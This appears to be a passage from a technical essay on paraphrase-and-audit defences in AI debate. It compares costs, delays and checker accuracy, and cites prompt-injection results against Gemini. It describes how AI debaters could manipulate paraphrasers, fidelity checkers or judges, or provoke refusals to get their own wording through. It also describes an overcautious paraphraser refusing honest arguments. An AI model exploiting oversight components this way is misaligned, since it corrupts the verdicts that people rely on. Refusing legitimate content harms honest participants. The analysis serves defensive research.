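| Gemini 2.0 Flash, paraphrasing | 77% | 53% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, paraphrasing, attacks adapted to it | 95% | 31% | 5% |

On Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing almost eliminated two of the three attacks. Shi and colleagues report success rates of 36% and 40% for attack A, although they also write that paraphrasing brought success close to zero for all three. The defence was much weaker on Gemini 2.0, where attack A succeeded 95% of the time after the researchers developed it against the paraphraser. The later test also used calendar events instead of emails, so the new model may not be the only reason for the change.

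Paraphrasing works best against random strings, which have no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. A fluent instruction is harder to stop because a faithful paraphrase keeps its meaning. The fallacies and extra claims in the detective debates would survive for the same reason.

Shi and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing made Gemini's answers worse by having it summarise 1,000 spam emails in response to ten different prompts. An internal Google rating model scored the summaries. With paraphrasing, the average went from 0.287 to 0.305 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 for Pro. They don't give the scale, and the standard deviations were about 0.08, so the scores show only that quality didn't obviously drop. A summary of a spam email can also be good even if the paraphrase changed "may" to "will". Shi and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing does more damage to complicated or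 detailed text, which their emails may not have included.

They also warn that the paraphraser may refuse to rewrite a text it considers harmful. This can be useful for an email assistant, because a refused attack never reaches the main model. It causes problems when the paraphraser is stricter than the model it protects. They don't report how often the paraphraser refused. In a debate, a debater would lose a turn with each refusal, perhaps for making an honest argument about a dangerous subject.

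The paraphrasing defence needs one extra model call, which has to finish before Gemini can start. An attack classifier can run at the same time as Gemini, because the operator can discard Gemini's answer if the classifier detects an attack. A smaller paraphraser would be cheaper to run but might lose more detail.

### Calls, tokens and money

In the running example, with six speeches and 90 claims, the original-only arrangement takes one call, to the judge. The both-versions arrangement takes seven, for six paraphrases and a verdict. The audited-paraphrase arrangement takes 31 if the checker compares whole speeches: six paraphrases, 12 checks (one in each direction per speech), 12 calls for each debater to accept or object to each paraphrase, and the verdict. Checking all 90 claims separately raises the checks to 180 and the total to 199. These counts exclude any disputes and the debaters'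 own speeches, which every arrangement needs.

Providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. Suppose each speech or paraphrase has 350 tokens (about 250 words) and each call needs another 250 tokens of instructions. Suppose also that a verdict takes 500 tokens to write, an objection 100 and a check 10, and that checkers and objecting debaters read both versions of a speech. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol.

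| Arrangement | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1 | 2,350 | 500 | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| Paraphrase on request (one speech, no audit) | 2 | 3,300 | 850 | $0.06 | $0.02 |
| Both versions | 7 | 8,050 | 2,600 | $0.17 | $0.04 |
| Audited paraphrase, whole speeches | 31 | 28,750 | 3,920 | $0.39 | $0.10 |
| Audited paraphrase, claim by claim | 199 | 188,350 | 5,600 | $1.73 | $0.43 |

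Actual bills could be higher because many models reason before they answer, and providers charge for the reasoning too. If every call used 500 tokens of reasoning, the claim-by-claim audit would cost about $4 more with Claude Fable 5.2, while showing judges only the original text would cost two cents more.

For a single important debate, even $6 hardly matters. People's time would cost more than the models. Comparing all 90 claims with their paraphrases would take one person half an hour, at 20 seconds per claim.

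Over a million training debates, the claim-by-claim audit would cost about $1.7 million at Claude Fable 5.2's list price, compared with $39,000 for showing judges only the original text. A laboratory that trains on its own hardware would pay less than list price, but the audit would still use far more computing power.

Most of the $1.73 pays for the 180 checks, which a specialised checker can do for much less. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, the decision system from the complaints study, on the same claims. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per 1,000 claims and Jev cost about five cents. At those rates, 180 checks cost $1.61 with GPT-6 Astra and less than one cent with Jev. With Jev as the checker and GPT-6 Sol in every other role, the audited debate costs about eight cents.

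That is still about eight times the cost of showing the same judge only the original text. The ratio shrinks if the judge votes several times on each debate, as Kenton and colleagues' judge did in training, because the operator pays for the paraphrases and the audit only once. With eight votes, auditing roughly doubles the cost.

Batch processing could also lower the cost, since Anthropic charges half price for it on models such as Claude Opus 4.5. But batches suit work that can wait, and a training run may need each set of verdicts before it can produce the next debates.

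### How long the judge waits

Many of the 199 calls can run in parallel. The trusted model can paraphrase a speech while the opponent writes its reply, as long as the debaters read each other's originals. Then only the processing of the last speech delays the verdict. That speech must be paraphrased first, then the checks and objections can run in parallel before the judge decides.

Suppose a paraphrase takes six seconds and the checks and objections take four. The judge then waits ten extra seconds. If the debaters may read only audited paraphrases of each other's speeches, each of the six speeches must pass the audit before the debate can continue, and the delay grows to a minute. It would be half as long if both debaters spoke at the same time in each round.

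When checks run in parallel, the audit has to wait for the slowest one. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) timed 120 judgments per model in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. GPT-6 Astra's median delay was 1.89 seconds at low reasoning effort, but one call in 20 took 3.86 seconds or more. At that rate, about nine out of 180 such checks would take at least 3.86 seconds. Jev's median delay was 0.15 seconds, and 95% of its answers arrived within 0.24 seconds.

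Repeated attempts would add more delay than slow checks would. Because a fast checker wrongly rejects about 11% of faithful claims, a perfectly faithful paraphrase of 15 claims would pass a one-way check only about 17% of the time. Nearly every speech would need some rewriting and a second round of checks, so it makes sense to redo only the rejected claims.

Even so, a minute or two is a short wait for an important decision, and a training system can run thousands of debates in parallel. Delay would be a serious objection only if somebody needed an answer immediately.

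### What the audit gives a debater to exploit

A debater may be able to gain by influencing the new models as well as the judge. Under original only, its speech has to influence the judge. Under audited paraphrase, the trusted model also reads the speech, and might strengthen a claim or follow an instruction hidden in the text. The checkers read both versions and might pass a paraphrase that they should reject. Objections give the debater another chance to influence a model or person, either to get stronger wording or to delay the debate.

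Shi and colleagues saw the same weakness in one of their defences, a classifier that read the outside text to look for attacks, because the text could be written to manipulate the classifier itself. Another classifier did not read the outside text and checked only whether Gemini's action made sense given the user's request. It was the strongest defence they tested, and even adapted attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

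A fidelity checker can't avoid the debater's text in this way, because it has to compare that text with the paraphrase. A script that looks for missing hedges or matches quotations also processes the text, but persuasive wording doesn't sway its results. That is a reason to keep such scripts in an audit even when a language model catches more errors.

The layers offer some protection, because a debater can get an inflated claim to the judge only if the trusted model makes the error, the checkers miss it and the opponent doesn't challenge it. Using the same model as paraphraser and checker would weaken this protection, since one weakness might affect both.

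Disrupting the debate is easier, because a single failure is enough. For example, if the operator shows the judge the original speech whenever the trusted model refuses to paraphrase it, a debater can get its own wording through by provoking a refusal. If the operator drops the speech instead, an honest debater can lose a turn because of an oversensitive filter. Sending refusals to a person avoids both problems, but only if refusals are rare.

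The paraphrase also blocks some attacks on the judge, as it did for Gemini. The term a in the earlier inequality, which could therefore be negative, should equal the errors from attacks on the new components minus the errors from attacks that no longer reach the judge.

It probably won't stay negative if debaters train against the system. Attack A reached its 95% success rate on Gemini 2.0 after 1,080 queries, far fewer than the number of debates in a large training run. But attacks B and C were less successful when adapted to the paraphraser than when developed without it. Shi and colleagues suggest that a defence can give the attacker a noisy signal to learn from while remaining vulnerable. Random variation in paraphrases might likewise slow a debater's training without removing the weakness.

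A plain warning worked better than paraphrasing against hidden instructions. Shi and colleagues added a message after the outside text telling Gemini not to reveal private information. Adapted attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded at most 11% of the time with this warning, which needed no extra model call. A debate judge's prompt could likewise warn it to ignore commands in the speeches. This would probably do little against rhetoric, since general warnings about persuasion gave little help to the judges in Cai and colleagues' study.

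### Who should ask for a paraphrase

Paraphrasing only on request avoids most of the cost and exposes fewer speeches to the trusted model's mistakes, but somebody has to know when to ask. The judge is a poor choice, because by then the judge has already read the rhetoric, and only 30% of the judges in the detective debates could name the manipulated side even afterwards. A judge can still usefully ask about jargon, since people usually notice when they don't understand a word. For anything subtler, the operator would have to give the paraphrase to a new judge who hasn't read the original.

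The opponent is better placed to request a paraphrase, because it can read a speech before the judge does and loses if the rhetoric works. But if requests are unlimited, it will make one for every speech, since a paraphrase might weaken a good argument. Allowing each debater one request would limit this. If two speeches are rewritten and each is audited as a whole, the debate needs 11 model calls instead of 31. Some debaters would still use their request on the other side's best honest speech, so the judge should see the original beside the paraphrase.

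A classifier could flag manipulative speeches before anyone else reads them, for six cheap calls per debate. An off-the-shelf classifier may flag too many harmless speeches to be useful. A Google content-moderation classifier flagged 31% of harmless spam email summaries in the Gemini 1.5 Pro test and 82% in the Flash test. Even if the classifier were good, debaters would learn in training to write rhetoric that it doesn't flag.

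The judge's own uncertainty is a poor trigger for rewriting a speech, because a judge won over by style may still be confident. Li and colleagues had Jev choose the better of two answers written in different styles. When the styles matched, Jev was right 85.4% of the time. When the wrong answer was more elaborately written, its accuracy fell to 76.6% and its confidence became less informative. Among verdicts it gave a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, 26 of 151 were wrong, compared with 7 of 136 when the styles matched.

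GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on the same pairs fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%, so where a stronger trusted judge is available, using it may be simpler than rewriting the speeches for a weaker one. At the $12 per 1,000 judgments that Li and colleagues measured, it would also be cheaper than having Claude Fable 5.2 write six paraphrases. This is not an option for the questions debate is meant for, where no available judge is strong enough.

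Random sampling is the one trigger that a debater can't influence, if the operator draws the sample after the speeches are finished, but it does little to discourage rhetoric. In the detective debates, using a manipulation gained a debater about 0.086 of a win. If a fifth of training debates used paraphrases, and paraphrasing halved the advantage in those debates, the average gain would fall only to about 0.077.

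Sampling is more useful for measurement. For each sampled debate, an operator could give one fresh judge the original speeches and another the paraphrases, then count how often the two disagree. Model judges also disagree by chance, so the operator would need to compare this rate with how often two judges disagree when both read the originals. A person could then review the debates where the verdicts differed and decide whether the cause was rhetoric in the original or distortion in the paraphrase.

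### Sending only uncertain claims to a stronger checker

An operator can also paraphrase every speech but reserve the expensive checks for difficult claims. Do Rosario and Atef tested this on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 45 from each of its 11 datasets. Jev judged every claim first, and its verdict stood if its probability was close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra decided. Do Rosario and Atef chose the cut-off for using Astra on one part of the data and scored the method on another, because choosing and scoring on the same claims made it look 1.7 points better than it was.

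On average, the method sent 29.9% of claims to GPT-6 Astra. It cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of the $8.93 for using GPT-6 Astra on every claim, with no detectable difference in balanced accuracy. But sending a similar share of claims at random cost $2.81, and its accuracy wasn't detectably different from GPT-6 Astra's either. The saving came from using GPT-6 Astra less often, and choosing claims by Jev's confidence contributed little to it.

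The last two columns below apply their results to the debate with 180 checks and nine distorted claims. The share of unsupported claims that pass under random escalation is a weighted average of the rates for Jev and GPT-6 Astra, not a measurement.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost of 180 checks | Distortions missed, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.01 | 2.1 |
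| About 30% escalated at random | 73.4% | 20.4% | $0.51 | 1.8 |
| About 30% escalated by confidence | 74.1% | 19.2% | $0.53 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $1.61 | 1.3 |

GPT-6 Astra passes far fewer unsupported claims than Jev, which is the difference that matters most to an audit. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this because Astra also rejects more supported claims. Using Astra for every check costs $1.60 more per debate than using Jev and catches about 0.8 more distortions. If each distortion has a 2% chance of spoiling the verdict, as in the earlier example, that prevents one wrong verdict in about 60 debates, for roughly $100. This is cheap for an important decision, but it adds $1.6 million to the cost of a million training debates.

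Confidence may be a better guide to which judgments to escalate on other tasks. Escalating by confidence beat random escalation at all six spending levels tested by Do Rosario and Atef, whose company sells claim verification. The gains were 0.7 to 2.5 points, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. Li and colleagues used 4,850 judgments that mixed comparisons between answers with checks against evidence. Escalating the 23% where Jev's confidence was lowest gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for random escalation at the same cost.

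The savings shrink when the questions are too hard for the cheap model. In a live test on two new sets of harder questions, Li and colleagues' system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but it escalated 74% of the comparisons and cut the cost by only a quarter. Subtle changes of certainty in a debate speech could be just as hard for a cheap checker. Escalation also wouldn't shorten the wait by much, since at least one of 180 checks would almost certainly go to the slower model.

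The safest version lets fast checkers approve claims but never reject them. GauntletScore's two fast readers work this way, and Hobbs and Hinson found that the pair settled 20% of claims without the slow third reader and were right on 98.7% of those. Their 74 mistakes let through about 1% of the benchmark's unsupported claims. This caution left the slow reader to check the other 80% of claims.
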